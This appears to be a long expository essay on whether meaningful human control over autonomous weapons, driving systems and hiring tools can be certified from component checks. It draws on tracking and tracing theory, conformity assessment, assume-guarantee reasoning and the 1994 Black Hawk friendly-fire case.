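# Whether meaningful human control can be certified by verifying component properties

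## What meaningful human control is and what a certificate says

An automated system is under meaningful human control when people control it enough to be properly held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers now also use it for cars, medicine and recruitment. They disagree on whether an assessor can certify such control by checking the parts of a system one at a time.

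A hiring tool shows the difficulty. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Delft University of Technology, describes one that scores recorded video interviews. The software links each candidate's facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity or conscientiousness. It learned those links from current employees' interviews and annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and the software lists the candidates who pass, but neither the employer nor the candidates get an explanation of the scores.

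Suppose the employer adds three safeguards: an override that lets a reviewer change any score, a log of every score and every change, and a training course for the reviewers. An assessor confirms that the override works, the log is complete, and every reviewer has passed the course. The employer then asks her to certify that people control the hiring. Her findings would all still be true if no reviewer had ever changed a score, or if the reviewers changed scores at random.

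### From attacks to job interviews

*How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), written for the Lieber Institute by Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, traces the phrase to a 2013 policy paper called *Killer Robots* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems). The paper came from Article 36, a British organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons, and it criticised the British government's position. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note left more room for autonomy. The note described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, called it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires on its own sensors, and judged that such an attack could be legal if the controlling system had properly assessed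 the rules of war.

Article 36 replied that promising human control is not enough, because even with a fully autonomous weapon some person sets some of the mission's parameters. The word "meaningful" distinguishes sufficient control from this minimal kind. The group asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" and gave three requirements, without claiming the list was complete. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a given object as a target, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

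The ministry's drafters expected testing and certifying the software for such a weapon to be slow and extremely expensive. Article 36 argued that, whatever the expense, treating the rule of proportionality as a problem for software testers would change the nature of the law itself. Under that rule, the civilian harm that commanders expect from an attack must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and nobody can state in advance how much harm is excessive. Applying the rule takes a moral judgement by a person who is free to obey the law or break it.

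*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for UN delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, reduces the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes left what lies between these points open for states to negotiate. Their open questions included whether there is a fundamental threshold of control, and whether anyone can assess which side of it a technology falls on.

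The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that people had dropped "over individual attacks" from the phrase "meaningful human control". As a result, some speakers meant control over weapon systems, others control over the critical functions of those weapons, and others control over each attack. These require different assessments, because an assessor can examine a weapon in a factory but cannot examine an attack that has not happened yet.

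A decade of diplomacy has produced longer lists. According to Zamani, states told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that humans must keep six things:

- sufficient information about the weapon and the setting;
- the ability to exercise the judgement that the law of war requires;
- the ability to limit the types of task and target;
- the ability to restrict how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates;
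- the ability to redefine its objectives;
- the ability to interrupt it or switch it off.

An engineer can test an off switch on a bench but can't test judgement the same way, because it depends on the person, the time available and the situation. Zamani objects that the list mixes legal structure with technical standards, and he concludes that the concept has yet to supply a clear and enforceable rule. He also argues that sufficient training shows that the operator is competent but does not imply any particular degree of control over the system, which applies directly to the hiring tool. The United States goes further and denies that there is any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context.

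The idea has met less resistance outside the military. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list work on automated vehicles, truck platooning, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and content moderation, and take driving and hiring as their own two cases. The justification is that transport accidents, medical practice and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. But the thing under control has changed again. An attack is a single event, while a hiring process runs for years, during which the staff, the applicants and perhaps the model change.

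### Tracking and tracing

The political debate left "meaningful" undefined, and two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone on a potent drug may not respond to reasons at all. Someone who has been brainwashed does respond to reasons, but the reasons are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond the individual mind to include machines, interfaces and the other people involved, and derive one condition of control from each of the theory's two requirements.

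Tracking is the requirement that the human-machine system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature of the room but stays where it is if only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature and not humidity. In the same way, a system tracks people's reasons if its behaviour changes when those reasons change.

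The 2018 paper takes a more exact version from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at a target, and let M be the system a commander relies on to find out. M tracks P if M would report P if P were true and would not report P if P were false. The system must do this for the morally relevant facts, and must also adjust its conduct to the reasons people draw from those facts.

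The word "were" matters because tracking concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may never have come up. A record of correct results therefore cannot establish tracking without some further argument about those circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs and not in the husky ones. A photograph of a husky in the snow would have exposed the fault. The hiring tool could have the same fault. If the performance reviews it learned from favoured one sort of employee, its scores may reflect resemblance to that employee rather than ability to do the job.

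Two features of the condition complicate certification. First, the definition does not settle whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, but also those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules that society has adopted even where its driver reads them differently. Two assessors can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it tracks the relevant reasons. Second, the reasons can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, and gets the result she wanted, has the weapon under meaningful human control in this sense, which is exactly why she is culpable. Likewise, an employer who wants to discriminate and uses a tool that does so is in control of the hiring, so a certificate of control would not show that the hiring is fair.

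Tracing is the requirement that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The requirement is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to her choice to drink knowing that she would drive. For an automated system, at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys it must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

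The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited their machine is but leave responsibility for its use to the military, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the machine because they lack training. Although each half of the condition is met by someone in the organisation, no individual meets both, and this creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody can properly answer for a harm.

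The two philosophers describe tracking and tracing as each a "necessary condition" of meaningful human control, and specify that the system should meet the tracking condition "demonstrably and verifiably". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also treat both conditions as necessary, and derive from them four properties that engineers can design for.

### What a certificate covers

Words such as "verify" and "certify" have settled meanings among professional assessors. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, and it may be detailed or general. The object of the assessment may be a product, process, system,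 person, organisation or any combination of these.

Verification and validation both require objective evidence that the stated requirements have been fulfilled. Verification confirms that a claim is truthful, and ISO's notes tie it to claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, and it can concern the future. An assessor can verify that the override stopped the tool in yesterday's trial, but the claim that reviewers at this firm will use the override to correct bad scores next year can only be validated, meaning confirmed as plausible.

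When the assessment succeeds, a statement is issued to give assurance that the specified requirements have been fulfilled. ISO calls this a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if an independent body does. A certificate is the formal document that results from certification. ISO adds that the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Product certifiers must also fix the scope of certification. *Scope of certification*, a page on which the EU Agency for Railways quotes the relevant international standard, lists what this involves: the product, the certification scheme, and the standards the product meets, with their publication dates. The same standard, in a checklist from the US Department of Agriculture, requires the certifier to confine evaluation and decision to matters within that scope. If the scope covers only the override, the log and the training records, an assessor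 who notices that the reviewers approve every score within two seconds cannot consider this in the evaluation or decision.

The statement is also limited in time. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* guidelines for validation and verification programmes, it is normally issued once and rests on the information available at that moment. Certificates can last longer because certifiers may repeat their checks at intervals, which ISO calls surveillance. Under *Article 44* of the EU AI Act, certificates are valid for at most four or five years, depending on the category of system, and any extension requires a re-assessment.

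So the assessor at the hiring firm could properly certify that version 4 of the tool, as installed on a given day in March, met the requirements for an override, a log and reviewer training in a named edition of a named standard. Whether she could also certify that people control the hiring depends on whether anyone has stated control as a requirement, and on what would count as evidence for it. ISO's definitions don't rule this out, since the object may be the tool, the reviewers and the firm together, and the requirement may be general.

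### Necessary and sufficient

Fuel is a necessary condition for a car to start, but not a sufficient one, since the battery may be flat. A mechanic who finds the tank empty knows the car will not start. If she finds it full, she has ruled out only one cause of failure. She could also check the battery, starter motor and ignition, and passing every check would be sufficient if the checks were complete and the parts worked together.

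Checks on an automated system work the same way. If tracing is necessary for control and no one at the firm understands the hiring tool, the assessor can refuse the certificate for that reason alone. Granting it is harder, because she needs reason to think that the properties on her list together amount to control.

One view is that an assessor can certify meaningful human control by confirming each component property on the right list. A rival view is that control arises only in how people, organisations and machines work together in use, so inspecting the parts cannot establish it. A more modest position is that an assessor may issue a certificate limited to a stated setting and period, and should renew it only on evidence from operation.

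## The case that control can be certified from its parts

An army that wants drones under meaningful human control has to write that demand into a contract, and the supplier has to know what will satisfy it. A regulator who wants to fine a firm for losing control has to show which duty the firm broke. Unless control can be specified in advance, nobody can require, buy, audit or enforce it. This is why *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) holds that the concept can serve a moral purpose only once people define it by "specific and measurable criteria". Written criteria also help operators. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against treating the person in charge as an ethical or legal scapegoat, and a reviewer who never received the time or information the criteria require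 can point to them.

Engineering offers a weaker precedent than it first appears to. Aircraft makers build planes from parts that suppliers have specified and tested, but the authorities certify an airplane as a whole and have no established basis for certifying its software components in isolation, as John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explained in *Modular Certification* (2001). According to his later slides, *Compositional Certification*, the US aviation regulator certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and has weak mechanisms for anything smaller. Certifiers examine both the whole system and the inside of every component.

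Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres. Engineers checked that the tyres could bear the aircraft's weight, shed water and survive the take-off run. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. Testing the tyre alone would not reveal this hazard, which might not exist on a different aircraft.

Aviation therefore supports one version of the view, in which assessors inspect every part closely and then argue separately that the parts work together. To do the same for human control, an assessor needs a list of things to inspect and a rule for combining the results.

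### Four properties an assessor could check

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list component properties. Besides the hiring tool, they discuss a car that can drive a whole trip by itself in normal conditions. The driver need not hold the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car shows a message and sounds a loud alert. The car does not monitor the driver, and its maker's advertising stresses how much it can do alone.

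The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. In car engineering, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system should work, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do in those conditions, and for whose reasons. For the car, the document might list safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. For the hiring tool, it might list the employer's aim of reducing discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how they present themselves. An assessor can read the document, ask whom the firm consulted, and test whether the machine stays inside the limits. She might drive the car to the edge of its permitted area to see whether the automation continues, or compare the hiring tool's pass rates for different groups against a limit the employer set beforehand.

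Moral limits are harder to test than geographical ones. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees on outcomes may not hold in real use, and they expect the moral boundary to stay blurred because people disagree about it. They describe the assessment as a deliberated analysis of a particular context, not a yes-or-no check. So an assessor can certify that a firm has drawn a boundary and that the machine stays within it. Judging whether the boundary is in the right place requires some other procedure, such as a panel that includes applicants.

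The second property is that people and machine have appropriate and compatible representations of the task and of each other. In a car, the dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver assumes that the automation has control after the software has assigned it to the driver. An assessor can test for this in a simulator by freezing the scene at random moments, asking drivers who is in control, and comparing their answers with the software's record. She also has to check how the software models people. A car that represents pedestrians only by position and direction of travel may cope with an adult at a crossing but fail with a child chasing a ball.

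With the hiring tool, the mismatch is over what competence means. The tool learned what counts as teamwork from old performance reviews, which may not match what managers mean by it now or what applicants think they are demonstrating. The assessor could ask several managers to score the same interviews against a written definition, then compare their scores with the tool's. If the managers disagree, the firm has no settled meaning for the tool to match. Researchers have begun this kind of measurement for drivers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires based on the four properties with data on how people drive.

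The third property is that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take its form from earlier research on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and should bear responsibility only where they have authority. The example car's design breaks this rule. The driver has the authority to take the wheel at any time and is responsible for the result, but a driver who has stopped paying attention is not able to drive, and the car cannot detect this. A UN regulation on driver assistance systems also leaves responsibility with the driver, which is fair under this rule only while the driver remains able to drive.

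At the hiring firm, managers have the authority to decide whom to hire. An assessor could mix deliberately wrong scores in with the real ones and count how many the managers correct. A manager who corrects none has the authority to decide but lacks the ability, regardless of their training record. But the result will go out of date. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that drivers may start speeding once the car helps them steer, and that the data a tool receives in use can drift away from its training data.

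The fourth property is an explicit link between what the machine does and people who know that they are morally responsible for it. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of that responsibility at the time (the forward link), and an investigator should be able to identify the human decisions behind any outcome afterwards (the backward link).

An assessor can audit the backward link by picking a rejected applicant at random and asking the firm to show from its records who set the pass mark, who chose the training data and who approved the tool. For cars, Autonomous Vehicle International describes a data logger that records transfers of control between driver and automation, so that investigators can tell which was in control when an accident happened. Checking the forward link takes an interview or an examination, because a log can show that a manager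 set the pass mark at 70 but not that she understood whom this would exclude.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this property may be stricter than the original tracing condition. They adopted it so that people can inspect tracing. Certification from parts depends on replacing a condition that is hard to observe with one that leaves evidence.

All four properties come in degrees. On their account, a system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, and more of any one brings more control, though they deny that the four together are sufficient. Deciding how much is enough takes a qualitative analysis of each situation, but a certificate needs a pass mark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same limitation in a study that applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The method showed where control broke down,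 for example where drivers' expectations did not match what the car did, but it gave no compliance score. Standards committees set thresholds for other qualities that come in degrees, such as noise and fire resistance, so a defender of the view can treat the missing threshold as unfinished work.

### Combining the results

Suppose the assessor has results for the machine and results for the operators. To combine them, she can borrow assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists use to verify large systems piece by piece. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) defines a contract on a component as a pair of properties: what the component guarantees (G), provided that its environment conforms to a given assumption (A). When the component is a machine and its environment is an operator, the argument runs:

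1. If the operator satisfies A, the machine guarantees G.
2. The operator satisfies A.
3. Therefore, machine and operator together guarantee G.

The argument is valid whatever A and G are, and different teams can establish the two premises separately.

Suppose a car drives itself on motorways and gives ten seconds' warning before a stretch it cannot handle, such as roadworks. Let G be the property that at every moment either the automation or an attentive driver is driving and can handle the conditions. Let A be the assumption that whenever the car gives this warning, the driver takes the wheel within ten seconds and drives attentively and competently from then on.

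Engineers can prove the first premise in stages. Before the alert, the automation drives in conditions it can handle. It still does during the ten seconds, because the car has not yet reached the roadworks. By the end of the ten seconds the driver has taken over, by assumption A. The car therefore always has a capable driver, so G holds. The proof relies on facts that engineers can test. At 108 km/h the car covers 30 metres a second, so it must always detect the roadworks at least 300 metres ahead. It must also keep driving safely while the alert sounds.

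The second premise is that the driver is awake, in the seat, able to hear the alert, and able to work out within ten seconds how to respond to the roadworks. If the maker shortens the warning to four seconds, the engineers' task gets easier, because the car only has to detect the roadworks from 120 metres away, but the driver's task gets harder. Engineers can always make their own premise easier to prove by assuming the driver can do more.

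No group of drivers will satisfy A every time, so a realistic certificate would state both premises as frequencies. If the machine breaks its contract in at most a fraction ε of handovers, and drivers break theirs in at most a fraction δ, then G fails in at most a fraction ε + δ of handovers. If the machine fails once in a million handovers and drivers respond too late once in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred, and improving the machine further would hardly lower it.

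Published safety proofs contain similar assumptions about people. The method in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) keeps a robot from colliding with a human driver on the assumption that the human will brake at least slightly to avoid an accident. Tumova (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, looks for the least demanding assumption that still guarantees safety. In one example, a person and a robot assemble parts together and must never work with the same piece at the same time. Because engineers can program only the robot, the method generates advice for the person, and safety is guaranteed only if the person follows it. The advice should restrict people as little as possible. For example, telling pedestrians never to cross the street would keep them safe, but telling them not to cross when a car is close is far more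 reasonable.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a controller that calls on a human operator when it cannot guarantee the required behaviour itself. The controller must also give the operator advance notice and avoid unnecessary calls. An assessor can measure the first requirement as a warning time and the second as a rate of false alarms.

A certificate must also cover what happens when the driver does not behave well. Rushby separates verification, which shows that something works correctly, from certification, which must also show that it cannot go badly wrong when other things are failing. He uses "certification" more broadly than ISO does. He therefore divides each contract into normal and abnormal cases. In the car, the abnormal assumption would be that the driver does not respond, and the abnormal guarantee would be that the car brings itself to a stop. International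 rules for automated lane-keeping already require this capability.

Rushby adds a requirement he calls partitioning, which is that a failed component must not be able to disturb the others except through the contract. In aircraft computers, the shared data network enforces partitioning. A car under human control can't have complete partitioning, because the driver must be able to override the automation at any time, and a driver who slumps onto the wheel may override it by accident.

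Fallbacks such as the automatic stop make the car safer by relying less on the driver, and as they cover more cases, the driver's control matters less to the outcome. If the car were safe whatever the driver did, its certificate would need no assumption about the driver, but it would not show whether the driver had control. Any remaining human control would belong to the engineers and regulators who set the car's limits.

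### Matching the assumption to the kind of control

The assumptions an assessor needs to make about operators depend on how they control the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of New South Wales, argue that control is meaningful only when people have enough cognitive resources to exercise it and the machine is predictable enough in its setting. They describe five patterns of control for military systems, each of which places different demands on people.

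| Pattern | How people control the machine | What people need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One operator directs or supervises it as it acts | Situation awareness: an accurate grasp of the machine, its surroundings and what is ethically at stake | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team shares the task | Awareness that is complete across the team, though each member has only part of it | The crew of a Reaper drone |
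| Prior | An operator gives precise instructions beforehand | Anticipatory awareness: the ability to foresee morally important situations | The Harpy, a munition that loiters for two hours in search of a radar to attack |
| Goal-based | An operator sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipatory awareness, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | Fictional "slaughterbot" drones that hunt people by their faces |
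| Human-machine teaming | People and machine coordinate as the task unfolds | Justified trust, built up over time | Soldiers and dog-shaped robots searching a house |

An assessor can see from the patterns which assumption to test and, sometimes, how a designer can make it easier to satisfy. The Harpy has a maximum loitering time, so its operator has to predict only two hours ahead. Its designers also did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities. An assessor can check both limits.

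She would have more trouble with another of their examples. An operator sends a drone to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings, and on the way the drone meets a funeral procession. The drone has followed its instructions exactly, but the operator may have lost meaningful control because she did not foresee the procession when she planned the flight.

Van Diggelen and colleagues consider situation awareness relatively well understood, and anticipatory awareness and system understanding much less so. Researchers still have to work out how to assess interfaces that support them. They think the fifth pattern is not yet feasible because machines show only elementary teamwork, so the science is least developed for machines that act for long periods without a person. They also argue that a certificate cannot make up for an operator's poor understanding. Someone might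 launch a slaughterbot trusting that its manufacturer and a certification agency had ensured it would behave morally, but both are too far from the attack, and know too little about its circumstances, to have made the moral decision.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends the list of parts beyond the machine and its operator. Its framework, meant for any autonomous system, separates the people and devices close to the system's operation, such as a driver or remote supervisor, from those further away, such as designers, trainers, regulators and society at large. For tracing, an assessor would identify everyone in the chain of control and check each person's knowledge and ability, with training or a licence as possible evidence. These checks lend themselves to certification. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture,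 because someone has to define and validate the relevant human reasons separately for each system.

Calvert also suggests that certification is part of meaningful human control, since it gives the certifier a role in the tracing condition. If so, the tool's behaviour traces back partly to the assessor at the hiring firm, and she needs to understand it as well as the managers do.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) call for feasible standards for certifying meaningful human control that are practical rather than conceptual. They follow the engineer M. L. Cummings, who argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons need certification at two levels, with people certifying that a target is lawful and testers certifying that the weapon identifies targets better than people do. Liu and Xu would extend this approach to other fields, such as automated driving. They also ask, but do not settle,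 how anyone can establish before deployment that a machine will do better than people.

Even a clear answer to that question would not show that the machine is under anyone's control, because the testers' certificate covers only its performance. A hiring tool could pass such a test by picking better employees than the managers do, even if nobody at the firm understood it, supervised it or answered for its mistakes.

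### Operators as components

A brake's data sheet gives the force it will deliver at a given temperature, and the next brake off the production line will perform much the same. Operators have no such data sheet, and the same driver responds differently when rested than when tired, and on the first day with a car than after a year. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists three ways a weapon's controller can lack the necessary awareness: not knowing the system, not knowing the situation, and automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output).

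The last of these is the hardest to handle with assume-guarantee reasoning. Liu and Xu report that people who supervise a highly reliable system for a long time become less attentive and less sensitive to signs that something is wrong. Making the machine more reliable can therefore make the assumption about the operator less likely to hold, so an assessor cannot establish the two premises separately.

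Tesla's Autopilot shows how a check on the wrong property can mislead. As Liu and Xu describe it, the system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and warned those who did not with a light, a buzzer and vibration. Accidents between 2016 and 2020 showed that this was inadequate. In a 2018 collision, for example, the driver had no hands on the wheel for six seconds and did not respond to the warnings. In 2021 Tesla added a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, and the car now restricts Autopilot when it detects distraction.

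Defenders of certification can reply that an operator needs only tested limits, not a fixed specification. Steel beams also vary in strength, and engineers design for a value that nearly all of them exceed. Human factors engineers, who study how people perform with equipment, do the same for operators by measuring a population under stated conditions and setting limits with a margin. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) cites a systematic review of studies on how long drivers take to resume control. Assumption A then becomes a claim that testers can confirm or refute, for example that 99 in 100 licensed drivers will take over safely within ten seconds.

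A monitoring system can also check part of the assumption during every journey. *Driver Availability Monitoring Systems (DAMS)* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, addresses performance requirements and test protocols for such systems. A car that detects an unavailable driver can slow down or stop, so its safety no longer depends entirely on a figure measured before it went on sale.

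This reply works well for the parts of A that concern behaviour, such as looking at the road and taking the wheel in time, but less well for understanding, which the second property and the forward link both require. A camera can show that a driver is watching the road, but not that she knows why the automation is about to disengage. Tested limits also hold only for conditions like those of the test. A driver's attention depends partly on how reliable the car is, so testers have to measure attention in that car or a very similar one, after drivers have used it long enough to form habits.

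## The case that control arises only in use

If a driver's attention depends on which car she drives and how long she has driven it, an assessor who measures it is examining a working arrangement rather than a part. Some researchers conclude that human control is always produced this way, from day to day, by people, organisations and their working habits, and that it does not exist before they start. A certificate can show that a lifeguard swims well, but whether anyone is guarding the pool this afternoon depends on what she is doing.

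Suppose two firms buy the same version of the hiring tool, with the same override, log and training course. At the first firm, a reviewer has twenty minutes for each candidate, later learns how the people she approved performed, and reports to a manager who asks what the tool got wrong. At the second, a reviewer has one minute, never learns how anyone performed, and must justify every score she changes because changes slow the process. Both firms would pass the inspection, but only the first firm's reviewers have much control over who gets a job.

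The items on the assessor's list matter only in combination, so adding review time and feedback, as a defender of certification will suggest, would not be enough. A reviewer can make little use of twenty minutes if she sees only the score, or of the interview recording if she has one minute to watch it. The assessor would have to study how the items work together at each firm, and return whenever the firm hired a new manager or raised its targets.

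### Safety as an emergent property

The engineering argument for this view comes from *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson separates safety from reliability, which is the probability that something meets its specification over time and under given conditions. A tester can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but cannot judge whether the valve is safe without knowing which plant it is in and what the equipment around it does. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact and cannot be determined from any part alone. A gun that fires every time is as reliable in a crowded shopping centre as in an empty desert, but it is less safe there.

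It follows that every part can work as specified while the whole fails. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. Neither the legs nor the software broke down. One could call this a mistake in the software's specification, but an inspector could recognise it only by considering the software and the legs together.

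Engineers who study a system by analysing its parts separately assume that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, that feedback loops do not link the parts, and that the interactions are simple enough to add in afterwards. Leveson accepts these assumptions for much of physics and for older machinery. They fail when a supervisor becomes less attentive as her machine becomes more reliable, because her behaviour depends on the machine's.

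In Leveson's account, a system stays safe because a hierarchy of controllers keeps its parts within limits. A regulator sets constraints for a company, the company for its managers, the managers for the operators, and the operators for the machine. Each level relies on feedback from the one below to know whether its constraints hold. A controller at any level needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process works, and a way to observe its state. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, had a goal and a way to act, since he could have stayed at the mooring. But he wrongly believed the doors to the car deck were shut.

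The reviewers at the second hiring firm are in a similar position. They can act because their override works, but they never learn how their hires perform, so they cannot observe the results or correct their understanding of what the tool does.

Leveson writes about safety, which differs from human control because a machine can be safe with nobody controlling it. Her argument applies easily to tracking, which is already a condition on the whole human-machine system, but less easily to tracing, which depends on what one person understands. An examiner could test that person's understanding in a classroom, but not whether the facts of a particular case will reach the person in time. In an accident that Leveson has analysed at length, the facts did not arrive in time.

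### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives as part of Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition mission that protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft, directed the coalition's air traffic. The weather was clear and the F-15 pilots were experienced.

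Leveson, Allen and Storey reconstruct the sequence in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. The Black Hawks entered the zone first, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside the zone. Half an hour later their pilots reported they were leaving for Irbil, deep in the zone. The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters had entered, with orders to search the area for hostile aircraft before other coalition flights came in. By then the helicopters were flying into mountains. Their radar returns faded from the AWACS screens, along with the symbol that marked them as helicopters.

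The lead F-15 pilot detected something flying low and slow. He queried its identification transponder and got no friendly reply. He reported the contact to the AWACS, and a controller told him the AWACS had no radar contact there. He tried a second identification mode, which showed a friendly reply for about one second and then none for four or five. When he reported the contact again, a controller said there were now radar returns at that spot but did not say they might be friendly. The pilot flew past, checked a booklet of silhouettes, and mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He and his wingman then each shot one down.

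Leveson and colleagues found that all the physical equipment had worked as intended, except possibly the identification system, whose intermittent reply nobody has fully explained. Between them, people in the operation knew almost every fact that would have prevented the attack, but the information did not reach those who needed it.

| Information | Who had it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The Black Hawks' flight schedule | Army headquarters, and an F-16 squadron whose leader had gone out of his way to get it | Nobody sent it to the F-15 squadron |
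| Permission for the helicopters to enter before the fighters' search | The helicopter crews and their commanders | Nobody told the F-15 pilots or the AWACS crew |
| The helicopters' presence in the zone | The AWACS controller for aircraft on their way to the zone | He thought they were near the border, and did not hand them over to the controller for the zone |
| Their destination | The Black Hawk pilots, who gave it by its code name | The controller did not know the code name and did not look it up |
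| The wingman's failure to identify the helicopters | The wingman | He radioed "tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as confirmation |
| The plan to attack an aircraft that nobody had properly identified | The F-15 pilots | An officer aboard the AWACS could have stopped them, but he expected them to ask him first, and they did not |

The radios show how a precaution at one level can depend on written orders from another. The helicopter pilots were on a different frequency from the fighters. The operation's commander later testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, which suggests it was not simply the pilots' error. The standing order told F-15 pilots to turn off their anti-jamming mode when talking to several other types of aircraft that lacked it, but the Black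 Hawk was not on the list, so the crews could not have spoken to each other even on a shared frequency.

Working practice had also moved away from the rules. AWACS controllers normally handed an aircraft over to a colleague when it crossed into the zone, but they did not do this for the Black Hawks, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border for a short time and two handovers seemed wasteful. Nobody had written a procedure for helicopters. Instructors had simplified the rules for opening fire in briefings. Two experienced "shadow" instructors were aboard the AWACS to help the new crew on its first day, but one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and nap.

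In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, calls this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concludes that the people involved behaved much as theory would predict, and that the event was a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation. Leveson and colleagues put more weight on the commanders, who had no means of detecting the drift. Snook attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers, but Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when sitting side by side.

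The task force commander got feedback, but it misled him. He regularly flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and the AWACS seemed to him to be tracking them well. He also flew F-16s and saw the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 squadron's briefings, so he assumed every squadron received them. A visiting assessor could have made the same mistake by sampling the wrong squadron. The operation had run for over three years without an accident.

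Other evidence points to individuals. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by US congressional investigators, notes that the pilots knew the standing order required them to report an unidentified aircraft to the command officer on the AWACS. About a week earlier, a senior officer had repeated the instruction after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an interception. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots was poor and that there was no reason to hurry. A component failure can therefore also explain the deaths, because a pilot broke a rule that would have given others time to intervene. Leveson and colleagues answer that the command knew about the indiscipline and held a meeting about it, but did not correct it.

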